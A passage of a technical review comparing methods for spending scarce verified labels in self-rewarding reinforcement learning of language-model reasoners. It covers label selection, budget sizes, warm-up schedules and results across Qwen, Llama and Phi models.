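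*Smart Picks in the Dark* reports more success with uncertainty. Its method, PivotTrace, needs no answers to measure uncertainty. It counts the points in a response where the model abandons one line of reasoning and starts another. Later tokens tend to refer back to these points, so the points appear as peaks in the attention from tokens 20 to 100 positions later. PivotTrace ranks the problems by the number of peaks in one response to each, then uses 100 labels to find where accuracy drops below 70% and below 30%. It leaves out the problems with the fewest peaks, rewards those between the two cutoffs by vote, and selects those with the most peaks for labelling.

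The paper compared seven rules on Qwen3-4B-Base, each with labels for 29.3% of about 14,000 problems. In one set of runs, all the remaining problems received votes. In another, training left out the 42% that each rule ranked as most certain.

| How the labels were chosen | All problems used | Most certain 42% left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| Disagreement among answers | 47.0 | 47.9 |
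| Token entropy | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Self-certainty | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Size and angle of hidden-state changes (CoE) | 47.3 | 47.9 |
| Movement and curvature of hidden states (CoT-Kinetics) | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention peaks (PivotTrace) | 48.9 | 49.5 |
| All problems labelled | 49.2 | |

Every signal beat random selection here, but only PivotTrace did so by more than 1.5 points. PivotTrace also scored higher with 4,136 labels than random selection did with 8,272 (47.7). *DE-Venus*, by Yang and colleagues, presents the same scores and shares authors with the first paper, so its comparison is not independent confirmation.

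PivotTrace discards the problems the model is most certain about, because the model usually solves them already, while CARE keeps the votes it considers most reliable. These choices conflict less than they seem to, because a unanimous vote gives no gradient. Discarding problems with unanimous votes therefore saves computation, though keeping them does no harm. The votes CARE keeps can help only where the rollouts still disagree, and its reliability score does not select for that.

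### Are the hardest problems the best choice?

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) recommend labelling the problems that the model fails most often. They ranked GSM8K problems by how often the starting model solved them in five attempts, then trained models with GRPO on 10% of the problems. For Qwen3-4B, training on the hardest tenth raised accuracy by 34.2 points, a random tenth by 29.5 and the easiest tenth by 3.5. The hardest problems also produced larger gains than random ones on Qwen3-14B (39.4 points against 34.9) and, narrowly, on Phi-4 (37.3 against 36.2).

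Yi and colleagues found the opposite on MATH. Qwen2.5-7B reached 68.3% with the hardest 30% of problems, compared with 70.8% with a random 30%. Qwen2.5-3B reached 57.8% with the hardest problems and 62.2% with the random ones.

The two results can be reconciled if hard problems help only when the model sometimes solves them during training. GRPO learns nothing from a problem unless its rollouts receive mixed rewards, and Pikus and colleagues measured how often this happened. For Qwen3-4B, it happened on 34% of steps with the hardest GSM8K problems and on 19% with random ones. A 14B model gained 39 points on this school arithmetic, so many of the early failures must have been easy to repair, perhaps because they concerned the form of the answer. A small model is more likely to keep failing the competition problems in MATH, and labels for problems it never solves produce no update. The corrective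 advantage gap also favours problems that are hard but sometimes solved.

Both groups used known answers to measure difficulty. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) selects problems without known answers. Its method, SHIFT, has the model answer each problem once and measures how far the model's hidden state moves from the start to the end of its reasoning. SHIFT picks problems where the hidden state moves far and that differ from those already picked. It then trains on the labelled problems alone, so it tests the choice of which problems to label without any votes.

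With seven labels from a pool of 350 MATH500 problems, SHIFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 40.0% to 62.7%. Random selection averaged 53.7%, and all 350 labels gave 66.0%. The test set had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. On a larger test of medical examination questions, ten labels chosen by SHIFT gave 50.4%, against 45.3% for random ones and 52.2% for the full training set of about 10,200. With so few labels, the choice of problems clearly matters, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether such labels can keep a training run rewarded by votes from collapsing.

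### What the label budget leaves out

In the experiments with CARE, the answers were already stored, so requesting a label took no time. A real run would have to wait for the labels. Wang and colleagues report 22 hours of training for the 4B model. With 64 problems per batch and two passes through the data, that comes to about 540 steps of two and a half minutes each. Annotators would have to solve about 13 competition problems within each step to keep the hardware from sitting idle. Automatic checks, such as running a program or querying a database, could keep up, but most human experts could not.

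A trainer could instead select problems on one pass and use their labels on the next, although the selection would then be based on an older model. Storing the answers would also help, since a problem selected twice would need labelling only once. PivotTrace and SHIFT avoid the delay by making the whole selection before training, but they cannot adjust it if votes go wrong later.

A count of labels also leaves out differences in their cost. Rules that select problems the model gets wrong tend to pick ones that people find difficult too, and Yang and colleagues note that reference answers in specialised fields require scarce expertise. The figures in *Smart Picks in the Dark* give a rough idea of how much more a chosen label can cost and still be worth buying. Its 4,136 chosen labels beat twice as many random ones but, with all problems in training, fell slightly short of labelling the whole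 pool, which takes 3.4 times as many. If each chosen label costs more than about two to three times as much as an average one, random labels may be better value.

One remedy would be to divide each problem's expected gap by its expected labelling cost and label the problems with the highest ratios. None of these papers tests this rule. Difficult problems may also have less reliable reference answers, and a wrong label on a problem with a large expected gap could do more harm than the vote it replaces.

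## How many labels are enough?

The number of labels needed depends on the goal. Training with a single label can raise a mathematics model far above its untrained score, because most of that gain doesn't require correct answers. To match a run with every problem labelled, TRAPO needed about 4,000 labels, GeoMin at most about 5,000, and CARE between 7,000 and 14,000. Nobody has yet measured how few labels prevent collapse, since the published budget curves appear to show each run's best score and not whether the score later fell.

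### What labels achieve on their own

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only labelled problems, using sets of three different sizes. At two of these sizes, they also ran TRAPO, which adds the unlabelled problems that pass its filter. Before this training, the model averaged 19.0 on their mathematics benchmarks.

| Labels | Labels alone | Unlabelled problems added | With TRAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
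| 1,000 | 39.4 | 3,000 | 42.6 |
| 4,000 | 43.1 | 12,000 | 45.6 |
| 45,000 | 45.5 | | |

Using all 45,000 labels raises the score by 26.5 points. The first 1,000 labels give 20.4 of those points, or 77%, and the first 4,000 give 91%. Each additional point takes about 800 more labels between 1,000 and 4,000, and about 17,000 more between 4,000 and 45,000.

The 77% figure overstates what the labels contribute, though. The untrained model scored only 18.2 on the multiple-choice test ARC-c, which is worse than guessing, so some of its low scores must come from answers in an unreadable form. A model can learn to fix that without labels, and the best label-free run, on all 45,000 problems, reached 38.3. Full labelling scored only 7.2 points higher. Training on 1,000 labels alone recovers 15% of that gap, and training on 4,000 labels alone recovers 67%. TRAPO recovers 60% with 1,000 labels and 3,000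 unlabelled problems. These percentages are more useful to a team that already has a label-free run working.

The same table allows a rough estimate of how many labels the unlabelled problems replaced. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the labels between 1,000 and 4,000, TRAPO's score of 42.6 corresponds to about 3,300 labels. Adding the 3,000 unlabelled problems therefore raised the score about as much as adding 2,300 labels would have.

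### Matching 45,000 labels with 4,000

With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, TRAPO averaged 45.6, against 45.5 for full labelling. In Yang and colleagues' table, TRAPO was ahead on six of nine benchmarks, level on Minerva (39.3), and behind on the 2024 AIME (24.3 against 25.1) and AMC (60.0 against 62.0), both sets of American contest problems. These results contradict the claim in their abstract that it outperformed the fully supervised model on all benchmarks.

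The mathematics result is best read as a tie, because three runs of the smaller TRAPO experiment varied by about ±0.4, four times the difference here. Even that range may understate the uncertainty, since the runs differed only in the order of the data. Labeling a different random set of problems could easily change the score by more. The lead is clearer on the three general benchmarks, at 59.7 against 57.3.

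A tie with full labelling is also a weaker result than it sounds. Ordinary training scored 45.5 with all 45,000 labels, but that is not the most those labels can achieve, since anyone who had them could ignore 41,000 and run TRAPO. Ordinary training may have fallen short because, as Yang and colleagues suggest, many passes over a small set can beat fewer passes over a large one. Their training times fit this explanation. On the same hardware, supervised training took about 25 hours on 4,000 problems and 57 hours on 45,000. If each response took about as long to generate in both runs, the model saw each problem in the larger set only about a fifth as often.

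A better control would label all 16,000 problems that TRAPO used, which would show how much the 12,000 missing labels would have changed the score. The paper makes this comparison only on smaller pools. In a pool of 4,000 problems, TRAPO with a quarter of them labelled scored 42.6, against 43.1 for training with all of them labelled. In a pool of 8,000 DeepMath problems, the scores were 38.7 and 39.9. The best label-free run on that pool scored 37.1, so labelling a quarter of the problems closed a little over half of the gap between label-free and fully labelled training.

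### More labels or more problems?

Yang and colleagues also varied the pool size and the labelled share together. They arranged their results by share. The table below arranges them by number of labels instead, which separates the two effects, and adds the two labels-only runs that fit.

| Labels | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 2,000 | Pool of 4,000 | Pool of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 39.7 | | | |
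| 250 | 40.6 | 40.7 | | |
| 500 | 39.1 | 41.0 | 41.7 | |
| 1,000 | 39.4 (all labelled) | 41.5 | 42.6 | |
| 2,000 | | | 43.8 | 44.1 |
| 4,000 | | | 43.1 (all labelled) | 45.6 |
| 8,000 | | | | 45.9 |

With a pool of 1,000 problems, the mathematics score was as good with 125 labels as with 1,000, so the limit seems to have been the number of problems. Starting from 500 labels, enlarging the pool to 4,000 problems added 2.6 points, whereas labelling the other 500 problems added 0.3. A team in that position should collect more problems before buying more labels.

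This advice has a limit. With 2,000 labels, enlarging the pool from 4,000 to 16,000 problems added 0.3 points, which is within the noise. With the pool at 16,000, doubling the labels to 4,000 added 1.5 points, and doubling them again to 8,000 added another 0.3.

With the smallest pool, the average score on the general benchmarks, which cover science and general knowledge, rose from 47.6 with 125 labels to 48.5 with 250, 51.2 with 500 and 52.1 with 1,000. A budget that looks sufficient on mathematics may therefore be too small for other subjects. The larger pools show no such steady rise, and these are single runs, but a difference of 4.5 points is hard to attribute to chance.

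The smallest budgets may look more effective than they are. No labels-only runs used 125, 250, 500 or 2,000 labels, so it is unclear how much of the 39.7 came from the 125 labels and how much from the other 875 problems. The budgets also exclude validation labels, which could easily outnumber the training labels at this scale.

Kato and colleagues varied the pool in a similar way in their imitation experiment with 200 labels. Training on unfiltered solutions to all 100,000 unlabelled problems gave an accuracy of 25.6%, barely above the untrained model's 25.2%. When they kept every solution that their checker accepted, accuracy was 27.2% with 10,000 problems and 27.4% with 100,000. Keeping only the most confident tenth of those solutions raised accuracy to 28.2% and 30.1%, respectively. With a standard error of about 2 points, none of these successive increases is certain, but they suggest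 that a larger pool helps mainly by letting the trainer be stricter about what to keep.

### A twentieth of the labels with GeoMin

Zhu and colleagues measured how GeoMin's performance changes with the label budget on Qwen3-8B-Base, using the harder problems in DeepMath. DeepMath has about 103,000 problems in total, so each percentage point of the budget represents at most about 1,030 labels.

| Share labelled | Number of labels, at most | Mathematics score |
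|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 0 | 42.7 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 44.2 |
| 5% | 5,200 | 46.9 |
| 10% | 10,300 | 47.9 |
| 20% | 20,600 | 48.4 |
| All (ordinary training) | 103,000 | 46.7 |

Labelling 5% of the problems was enough to match full labelling. With 10% and 20% labelled, GeoMin scored higher than the fully labelled run, probably in part because it triples the advantages on some labelled problems and the fully labelled run did not. Lowering that extra weight reduced GeoMin's score. The higher scores therefore don't show that the remaining labels did harm. A fair comparison would need a run with every problem labelled and the same weighting, which the paper does not include.

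It is harder to say whether GeoMin needed the unlabelled problems. The run without them scored 46.2 with 10% of the labels, within half a point of full labelling, but it kept the special weighting and so is not a true labels-only control. Zhu and colleagues also do not state whether this run stopped at step 100, where the labelled stage normally ends, or continued to step 400. If it stopped early, some of the 1.7 points may reflect less training. Running ordinary GRPO on the same tenth of the problems for all 400 steps would answer the question.

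The same question applies even more to the smallest budget. If the first stage again lasted 100 steps with 128 problems in each, the model trained on every labelled problem at least 12 times before it trained on any unlabelled one. The model scored 1.5 points above label-free voting. Without a control, it is unclear whether the gain came from the filter, the repeated training on verified answers, or both.

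### What 40% means for CARE

Wang and colleagues found that, on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the labels and surpassed it with 80%. With 20%, it scored 25.7, against 26.7 for full labelling.

These percentages are based on queries, not distinct problems, so they are not comparable with GeoMin's. Over the two passes through the data, a 40% budget allows about 13,900 queries. A trainer who stored the answers would need between about 7,000 labels (40% of the pool), if CARE chose the same problems on both passes, and about 13,900 (80%), if it never chose the same problem twice. In the latter case, CARE saved only a fifth of the labels in the run that matched full labelling.

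The 1.7B model also had a smaller gap to close. Full labelling beat label-free voting by 3.5 points on that model but by 9.1 on the 4B model, where CARE with a 20% budget remained 4.1 points short of full labelling. On Phi-4-mini, a 20% budget already matched full labelling in mathematics, with both scoring 30.1. Wang and colleagues varied the budget only on the 1.7B model, so there is no good reason to expect 40% to be enough for the others.

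### One label

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the budget to a single label in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one problem, with 128 copies in each batch and eight rollouts for each copy. They did not use self-generated rewards. The paper's scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

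| Labelled problems | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 17.6 |
| 1 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 35.9 |
| 7,500 | 36.7 |

One label thus gave 95% of the improvement that 7,500 gave. However, choosing that problem took 1,209 labels, because Wang, Yang and colleagues first trained on all the labelled problems and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each had varied. The ranking was not essential. Almost every problem they tried alone, including some with low ranks, raised the MATH500 score by 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems on which the model could hardly ever earn a reward.

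The label does not even have to be accurate. One of the two problems in the second run asks for a wind speed, and the correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70. The answer key has 12.8, so the label can hardly have taught the model the correct value. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6%, so a majority vote would have been more accurate than the label.

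Some of the gain from training on a single problem evidently came from learning how to present an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that better formatting may account for most of the gain from some single problems, and for a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. When they trained the model with no reward, only a bonus for less predictable text, its MATH500 score still rose by 27.4 points. The best single problem raised the score by 37.6 points, from 36.0 to 73.6, so nearly three quarters of that improvement was available without any label.

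In the one-problem runs, the model solved its only training problem almost every time by step 100, yet its test scores kept rising for more than 1,000 steps. It overfitted only after about 1,400 to 1,800 steps, when its reasoning on the training problem became a mixture of languages while its answers to test problems stayed readable. This is good evidence that a model can improve a great deal with very little verified data, but not that one label can anchor a run that also trains on thousands of votes. A single label cannot calibrate a filter or show whether accuracy on other problems is falling.

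### No labels

In *SeRL*, Fang and colleagues started from 500 problems without answers, so their method used no labels in training. They ran it for three rounds. For comparison, they trained the same models on 7,500 MATH problems, once with verified answers and once with votes. The table shows averages over their five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
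|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| 7,500 problems, verified answers | 53.8 | 69.6 |
| 7,500 problems, majority votes | 54.6 | 70.2 |
| SeRL, one round | 52.8 | 69.9 |
| SeRL, three rounds | 54.7 | 71.0 |

On both models, SeRL scored higher after three rounds than training with 7,500 verified answers did after one. But after one round each, SeRL was a point behind on Llama and level on Qwen. Most of the improvement on Llama came from one benchmark of word problems with tables, where verified training raised the score from 46.4 to 69.9.

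The comparison between the two runs on the same 7,500 problems is more important, and there votes did at least as well as verified answers. When even a full set of labels adds nothing, any budget would seem to be enough, even zero, so no experiment in such a setting could show how many labels are needed.

SeRL needed protection against collapse, but a filter on the majority answer's share of the vote provided it without labels. When Fang and colleagues removed the filter, this model too learned to answer 0. Its accuracy on MATH500 began to fall sharply after about 100 steps and ended at 11.6%, compared with 52.6% with the filter.

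Training can therefore avoid collapse without any labels, at least over three rounds on fairly easy problems. In the CARE experiments, by contrast, training collapsed despite nearly 7,000 randomly placed queries. A team that keeps checkpoints and only wants to know when to stop needs just the 100 to 200 labels required for monitoring.

### Why no percentage carries over

In *DE-Venus*, Yang and colleagues report that GeoMin needs only 10% of the labels to beat full supervision, and PivotTrace 29.3%. They also describe safety training that keeps as little as 13% of the relevant data, but this reduces the number of training examples, not labels. These figures can all be correct because each applies to a particular method, data pool and comparison.

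Label percentages don't transfer well between pools of different sizes, partly because calibrating a filter or measuring accuracy takes a certain number of labels regardless of pool size. The effect of labels that only score their own problems, by contrast, depends on their share of the pool. Even with that share fixed at a quarter, TRAPO scored 40.6 with the smallest pool and 45.6 with the largest.

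The room for improvement over voting matters at least as much. Using verified answers instead of votes made no difference in Fang and colleagues' experiments, but it added 4 points in GeoMin's and more than 80 on the logic puzzles with Qwen3-8B. A method that recovers nine tenths of the difference would be within half a point of full labelling in GeoMin's experiments, but about 8 points short on the logic puzzles. We can therefore infer little about tasks where voting fails from results on tasks where it already works well.

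The number of labels needed can depend on both the method and the model. With the same model and 10% of the same problems labelled, TRAPO recovered 28% of the difference between voting and full labelling, while GeoMin outperformed full labelling. Yang and colleagues found that labels were a better guide to the unlabelled problems on models that already learned well from labels, and they recommend TRAPO mainly for such models. Models also differ greatly in how many steps they can train on their own votes before collapsing, so a label budget that is safe for a short run may not be safe for a longer one.

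A team can find out how many labels it needs most reliably by running a pilot. It could label a few hundred problems, train once on half of them and once on all of them, and compare both results with a label-free run on the same pool. If the second half of the labels adds little, the team should probably get more problems or a better filter next. But the pilot has to be large enough to detect the difference. In the labels-only runs of Yang and colleagues, doubling the number of labels added about 1.9 points between 1,000 and 4,000 labels, which one pair of runs would usually reveal. Beyond 4,000 it added about 0.7, little more than the noise between two single runs, so detecting it would take several runs at each size.

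## How should the mix change as training proceeds?

The best-supported schedule starts with labelled problems alone and adds unlabelled ones once a filter can assess their votes. It is much less clear when to use the labels. There are reasons to use them early and to hold some back, but no study discussed so far compares the two at the same total budget.

Many methods keep the mix constant. *DecomposeRL* assigns each claim permanently to the labelled or unlabelled set, and plain mixing does the same with problems. In *DE-Venus*, Yang and colleagues choose both sets before training and refine only the supervision during it. Even with fixed sets, a trainer can decide when the unlabelled problems enter the updates and how much weight each set gets.

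### Labels first

TRAPO updates the model only on labelled problems for several epochs while it records how agreement changes on the unlabelled ones. Yang and colleagues varied the length of this warm-up, using 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems.

| Warm-up (epochs) | Mathematics | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.2 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 41.6 | 54.3 |
| 5 | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 8 | 43.1 | 56.6 |
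| 12 | 42.1 | 55.6 |

With two epochs of warm-up, adding the unlabelled problems gave no improvement over training on the 1,000 labels alone, which scored 39.4 in mathematics and 52.1 on the general benchmarks. Extending the warm-up from two epochs to five raised the mathematics score by 3.4 points, far more than the ±0.4 variation between repeated runs.

The ranking of the three longest warm-ups is less reliable. On each of nine benchmarks, the eight-epoch run beat the five-epoch run by 0.3 to 0.6 points and the twelve-epoch run by 0.3 to 0.7. Separate training runs rarely differ so evenly, especially on contests with only 30 problems. The paper also gives eight epochs as the setting for its main experiment, but the main results match the five-epoch row. It seems safe to conclude that two epochs are too few, but not that eight are better than five.

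A longer warm-up also lets the model learn more before the unlabelled problems enter and gives the filter more pass rates to compare. The first selection uses three pass rates per problem after a two-epoch warm-up and nine after an eight-epoch warm-up. Yang and colleagues list a run that could separate the two effects, with a five-epoch warm-up and every unlabelled problem admitted. It scored 39.2 in mathematics, against 42.6 with the filter, which suggests that the warm-up helps mainly through the filter. However, its score on every benchmark is identical to that of plain mixing with majority votes, so the figures may come from a run without a warm-up.

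GeoMin's first stage lasts 100 of its 400 steps. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, the mathematics score fell by 3.7 points to 44.2, only a point above plain mixing, and the general score fell by 2.8. Removing the second stage, which brings in the unlabelled problems, lowered the mathematics score by less than half as much. However, the first stage also gives extra weight to some labelled problems, so the 3.7-point drop reflects more than the order of the data. Zhu and colleagues did not vary the length of the first stage.

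They do argue against long warm-ups, partly because TRAPO generates rollouts that it doesn't train on. With eight epochs and eight rollouts per problem, it generates 192,000 of these, three times as many as it generates for the labelled problems. Zhu and colleagues add that a model trained for long on a small labelled set has less left to learn when the other problems are introduced. The lower score after twelve epochs fits this but, for the reasons above, is weak evidence.

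A fixed number of epochs probably won't carry over from one setup to another. TRAPO's eight epochs visit each labelled problem eight times. GeoMin's first stage makes 12,800 visits to as many as 10,300 labelled problems, which could be little more than one visit each. Ending the warm-up when the filter reaches a chosen precision on labelled problems held back from training would make more sense. A model whose hidden states are slow to separate correct from incorrect work would then get the longer first stage that Zhu and colleagues recommend.

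### Bringing in the unlabelled problems

After the warm-up, the filter determines the mix. In the smaller TRAPO experiment, labelled problems make up 77% of the training set if the filter admits a tenth of the unlabelled ones, and 53% if it admits three tenths. The labelled share falls further only if the filter admits more unlabelled problems.

GeoMin changes the mix more abruptly. If a tenth of each batch of 128 is labelled and the filter admits 70% of the unlabelled problems, the labelled share drops from 100% at step 100 to about 14% at step 101 (13 labelled problems and about 80 admitted ones). A gradual change would give the trainer time to notice if the filter was admitting wrong votes, but Zhu and colleagues did not test one.

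Earlier work on semi-supervised learning often changed the mix gradually. For example, Lee's 2013 pseudo-label method for image classifiers raised the weight of unlabelled examples from zero as training proceeded. FixMatch (2020) used a confidence threshold instead. Zhu and colleagues note that later methods adapt the threshold to balance the reliability of pseudo-labels against the number used.

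CARE, the method of Wang and colleagues, collects labels at a steady rate throughout training. In the larger mathematics runs, each batch contributes about 13 labelled problems and 16 votes. The balance can still shift because CARE weights each vote by its estimated reliability. If the average estimate fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the labelled problems' share of the total weight would rise from 47% to 62%.

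### A falling weight for demonstrations

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) reduces the weight of a small trusted set as training proceeds. Its method, FEST, uses 128 demonstrations, each a complete worked solution for the model to imitate. The rest of the roughly 46,000 problems have verified answers for scoring the model's own attempts, so FEST is not a self-rewarding method.

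Each step of FEST makes the demonstrations more likely and the model's own responses to the same problems less likely. The strength of this push is

$$\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r^--r^+)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, which Yan and colleagues set between 0.001 and 0.1. The quantity $r^+$ is the change in the demonstration's log-probability since the start of training, and $r^-$ is the same change for the model's own response. At the start both are zero and $\sigma$ is 0.5. With $\beta=0.01$, it falls to 0.27 once $r^+$ exceeds $r^-$ by 100, and to 0.05 once the difference is 300. In a 5,000-token solution, a difference of 100 is only 0.02 per token. The weight therefore falls as the model learns the demonstrations, without a timetable.

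Yan and colleagues consider this decay vital because the set is small. Each step uses all 128 demonstrations, so a 600-step run uses each one 600 times. With this set, FEST outperformed methods that used far more demonstrations. The paper also cites an earlier method, HPT, in which the share of demonstrations fell to 2% by the end of training.

When FEST reduces the weight of its demonstrations, training relies more on verified answers to thousands of other problems. A semi-supervised run that did the same with its labels would rely more on the model's own votes, so FEST's schedule is not a good reason to phase out verified labels in self-rewarding training.

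Imitation also carries a different risk of memorisation, because it keeps pushing the model towards one exact text. A verified label rewards any rollout that reaches the right answer and has no effect once all of them do, so under GRPO its weight already falls without any adjustment. Suppose that 32 problems in a batch of 128 are labelled. After many visits, only 8 of them might still produce both right and wrong rollouts, while votes are still divided on 72 of the 96 unlabelled problems. Labelled problems would then be a quarter of the batch but only a tenth of the problems that affect the update.

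A trainer who reuses a small labelled set may therefore lose much of the anchor without changing any setting. Releasing the labels in stages would help. With 1,000 labels, one could start with 600 and add 100 at intervals, so that the batch always contains labelled problems the model has not yet learned. This needs no extra labels, but it leaves a filter with fewer labels to use as a reference early in training.

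### The case for spending early

Some labels have to come first, because a filter that learns from labels can't work without them. The dynamics of voting give a second reason to use labels early. *Co-RL* (2026), which studies models that learn from one another's votes, proves that when a model trains on its own votes between two answers, a probability of one half is an unstable point, and training moves the probability away from it in either direction.

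A small amount of labelled training at the right time can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 45% of the time. Further training on majority votes tends to eliminate the right answer, but if labelled training first raises the figure to 55%, voting tends to eliminate the wrong one. With more than two answers, the right answer only has to be more common than each of the others, which can happen well below 50%.

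Waiting also makes it less likely that a labeled problem will have a correct rollout to reinforce. At 45% accuracy, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct answer 99% of the time, compared with 34% of the time at 5% accuracy.

In Ding's analysis, too, a shared error grows only while the model is undecided on many problems, and larger groups of rollouts narrow the range in which this happens. Early labelled training could move the model out of that range before voting begins. In the earlier example, the model gave its preferred answer 62% of the time, and the critical number of problems was 506. If a warm-up on labelled problems raised that rate to 73% on the unlabelled problems as well, the critical number would be about 4,500 by the same formula.

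The ninefold increase depends on the assumed coupling and on how well training on labelled problems carries over to others. It also reflects confidence alone, so a warm-up that made the model confident in wrong answers would protect it from a shared answer just as well. Ding adds that initial confidence does not guarantee stability in a real network, where the couplings change during training.

Collecting labels early also lets the trainer reuse each one more, provided that it stores the answers. In a run of eight epochs, a label collected before the first epoch can be used to score the model's answers to that problem in all eight, but one collected before the last can be used in only one. Labels collected evenly over the epochs can be used in 4.5 epochs on average. The extra uses become less valuable as the model learns the answers, so this advantage is largest in short runs.

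### The case for keeping some labels back

Votes often get less accurate late in a run, as they did before the collapses that Wang and colleagues observed, so verified labels added then tend to correct more errors. Verifying ten random examples corrects three wrong votes on average if votes are 70% accurate, and six if accuracy falls to 40%. Labels chosen during training also show the trainer where the current model goes wrong, which labels chosen before training cannot do.

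Votes do not necessarily become less reliable as soon as training starts. Wilson and colleagues compared updates from votes and from verified answers on the same 256 problems, using the model before training and after 20 steps of training on votes. The misdirected part of the voted update fell from 0.48 to 0.24 times the size of the verified update. Votes had become a better guide over those steps, so steadily raising the labelled share from the start would have added labels while the need for them was falling.

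A correct reference answer stays correct throughout training, but the information around it can go out of date. Wilson and colleagues found that votes taken from the frozen starting model lose much of their value as the model changes. The choice of which problems to label and any filter trained on old rollouts also become outdated, and fresh labels are most useful for updating these two.

Labels saved for late in training may be useful only briefly, because a label helps only when the vote is wrong and at least one rollout is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early in training 30% of votes are wrong and 90% of those problems still have a right rollout. Then 27 of 100 random labels would help. If later 50% of votes are wrong and 70% of those problems have a right rollout, 35 would help. After a collapse, with 90% of votes wrong and right rollouts on only 10% of those problems, just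 9 would. A trainer who holds labels back should therefore use them when accuracy starts to fall, not after the collapse.

### A rule that responds to falling accuracy

A trainer could adjust the labelled share by regularly checking the model's votes on a random set of problems whose answers stay hidden from training. Let $q$ be the measured accuracy of the votes, and let $w$ be the largest share of the batch that may consist of wrong votes. If the trainer labels problems at random, the required labelled share is

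$$f=\max\!\left(f_{\min},\;1-\frac{w}{1-q}\right),$$

where $f_{\min}$ is the share to label even when all is well. The following figures are an illustration, not results. They assume batches of 64, $w=25\%$ and $f_{\min}=10\%$.

| Measured vote accuracy | Labelled share | Labels per batch | Expected wrong votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 6 | 12 |
| 70% | 17% | 11 | 16 |
| 60% | 38% | 24 | 16 |
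| 50% | 50% | 32 | 16 |

The number of labels rises steeply as accuracy falls, so the rule needs a spending limit. Dropping votes would often cost less than buying labels. At 60% accuracy, a trainer can also reach 16 expected wrong votes by keeping 6 labels and training on only 40 of the other 58 problems. If a filter chooses which 18 to drop, fewer than 16 wrong votes should remain. Since much of CARE's advantage seems to come from dropping doubtful problems, a sensible rule would drop problems first and buy more labels only if that is not enough.

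Measurement error is another difficulty. With 100 monitoring problems and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points. A reading of 65% by chance would raise the number of labels ordered per batch from 11 to 18, even though the true accuracy hadn't changed. Averaging several readings would make the rule steadier but slower, and some models fail quickly. The Llama model in He and colleagues' comparison failed by step 40, which allows only two checks at intervals of 20 steps. Checking 100 problems that often, with eight rollouts each, would add about 8% to the number of rollouts.

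None of the semi-supervised methods discussed here raises the labelled share in response to measured vote accuracy. CARE comes closest because it gives less weight to votes that its classifier rates as unreliable, but its labelled share was fixed in the experiments. Wang and colleagues' budget constraint would allow uneven use of labels, but they did not test this. GeoMin adapts its cut-off to each batch, but because the cut-off is relative, it might not respond if all the votes got worse together.

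### Comparing schedules at a fixed budget

The warm-up experiments do not show when to collect labels, because TRAPO and GeoMin have all their labels from the start and only delay the unlabelled problems. CARE's budget experiments change the total number of labels, not their timing. A direct test would give every run the same number of labels and vary only when they arrive.

Wang and colleagues' setup would suit this well. Two passes through 17,398 problems in batches of 64 take about 544 steps, and a 20% budget allows about 6,960 labels. Four schedules would cover the main possibilities.

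| Schedule | Use of the 6,960 labels |
|---|---|
| Early | Every problem in the first 109 steps, then none |
| Even | About 13 problems in every batch |
| Late | None in the first half, then about 26 problems in every batch |
| Adaptive | Set by measured vote accuracy, up to the same total |

In the first set of runs, all four schedules should choose problems at random, so that differences in timing are not confused with differences in selection, and should use each label only once. A second set of runs could store and reuse labels to show how much schedules that acquire them early gain from the extra uses. The adaptive schedule also needs labels for monitoring, so the other three should receive the same number of additional labels, either to use for training or to leave unused. The report should state which option was chosen.

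If single runs vary by about half a point, five runs per schedule would give a standard error of about 0.3 points on the difference between two schedules. The 20 runs would take 440 hours, or about 18 days, on one eight-GPU machine, at roughly 22 hours per run for the 4B model.

The results would help decide between the arguments above. If the undecided period matters most, the early schedule should delay or prevent collapse even though its last 435 steps use only votes. If late errors matter more, the early schedule should lead at step 109 and then fall behind. The late schedule may fail because training collapses before the first label arrives.

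The winner could also depend on how one scores the runs. Wang and colleagues define the aim as the best checkpoint reached within the budget. Under that definition, labels used after the peak help only if they lead to a higher peak, which favours using labels early. A team that intends to keep training the model should care more about accuracy at the end, so the experiment should report both measures.

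## Do the results hold for other models, subjects and human judgements?

The benefits of using labels selectively extend beyond Qwen models and beyond mathematics. CARE performed nearly as well as full labelling on Phi-4-mini and on logic puzzles, and TRAPO made use of unlabelled problems from subjects its labels didn't cover. But the gains on Llama are too small to distinguish from noise, and the TRAPO, GeoMin and CARE papers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. There is hardly any evidence about code or human preferences.

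### Models other than Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

Yang and colleagues ran TRAPO on two more models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects. The second is a small Qwen model that had already been trained on the worked reasoning of a much stronger model.

| Model and tests | Before training | Votes, no labels | TRAPO | All 2,000 labelled |
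|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 17.1 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama 8B, general | 21.1 | 17.6 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
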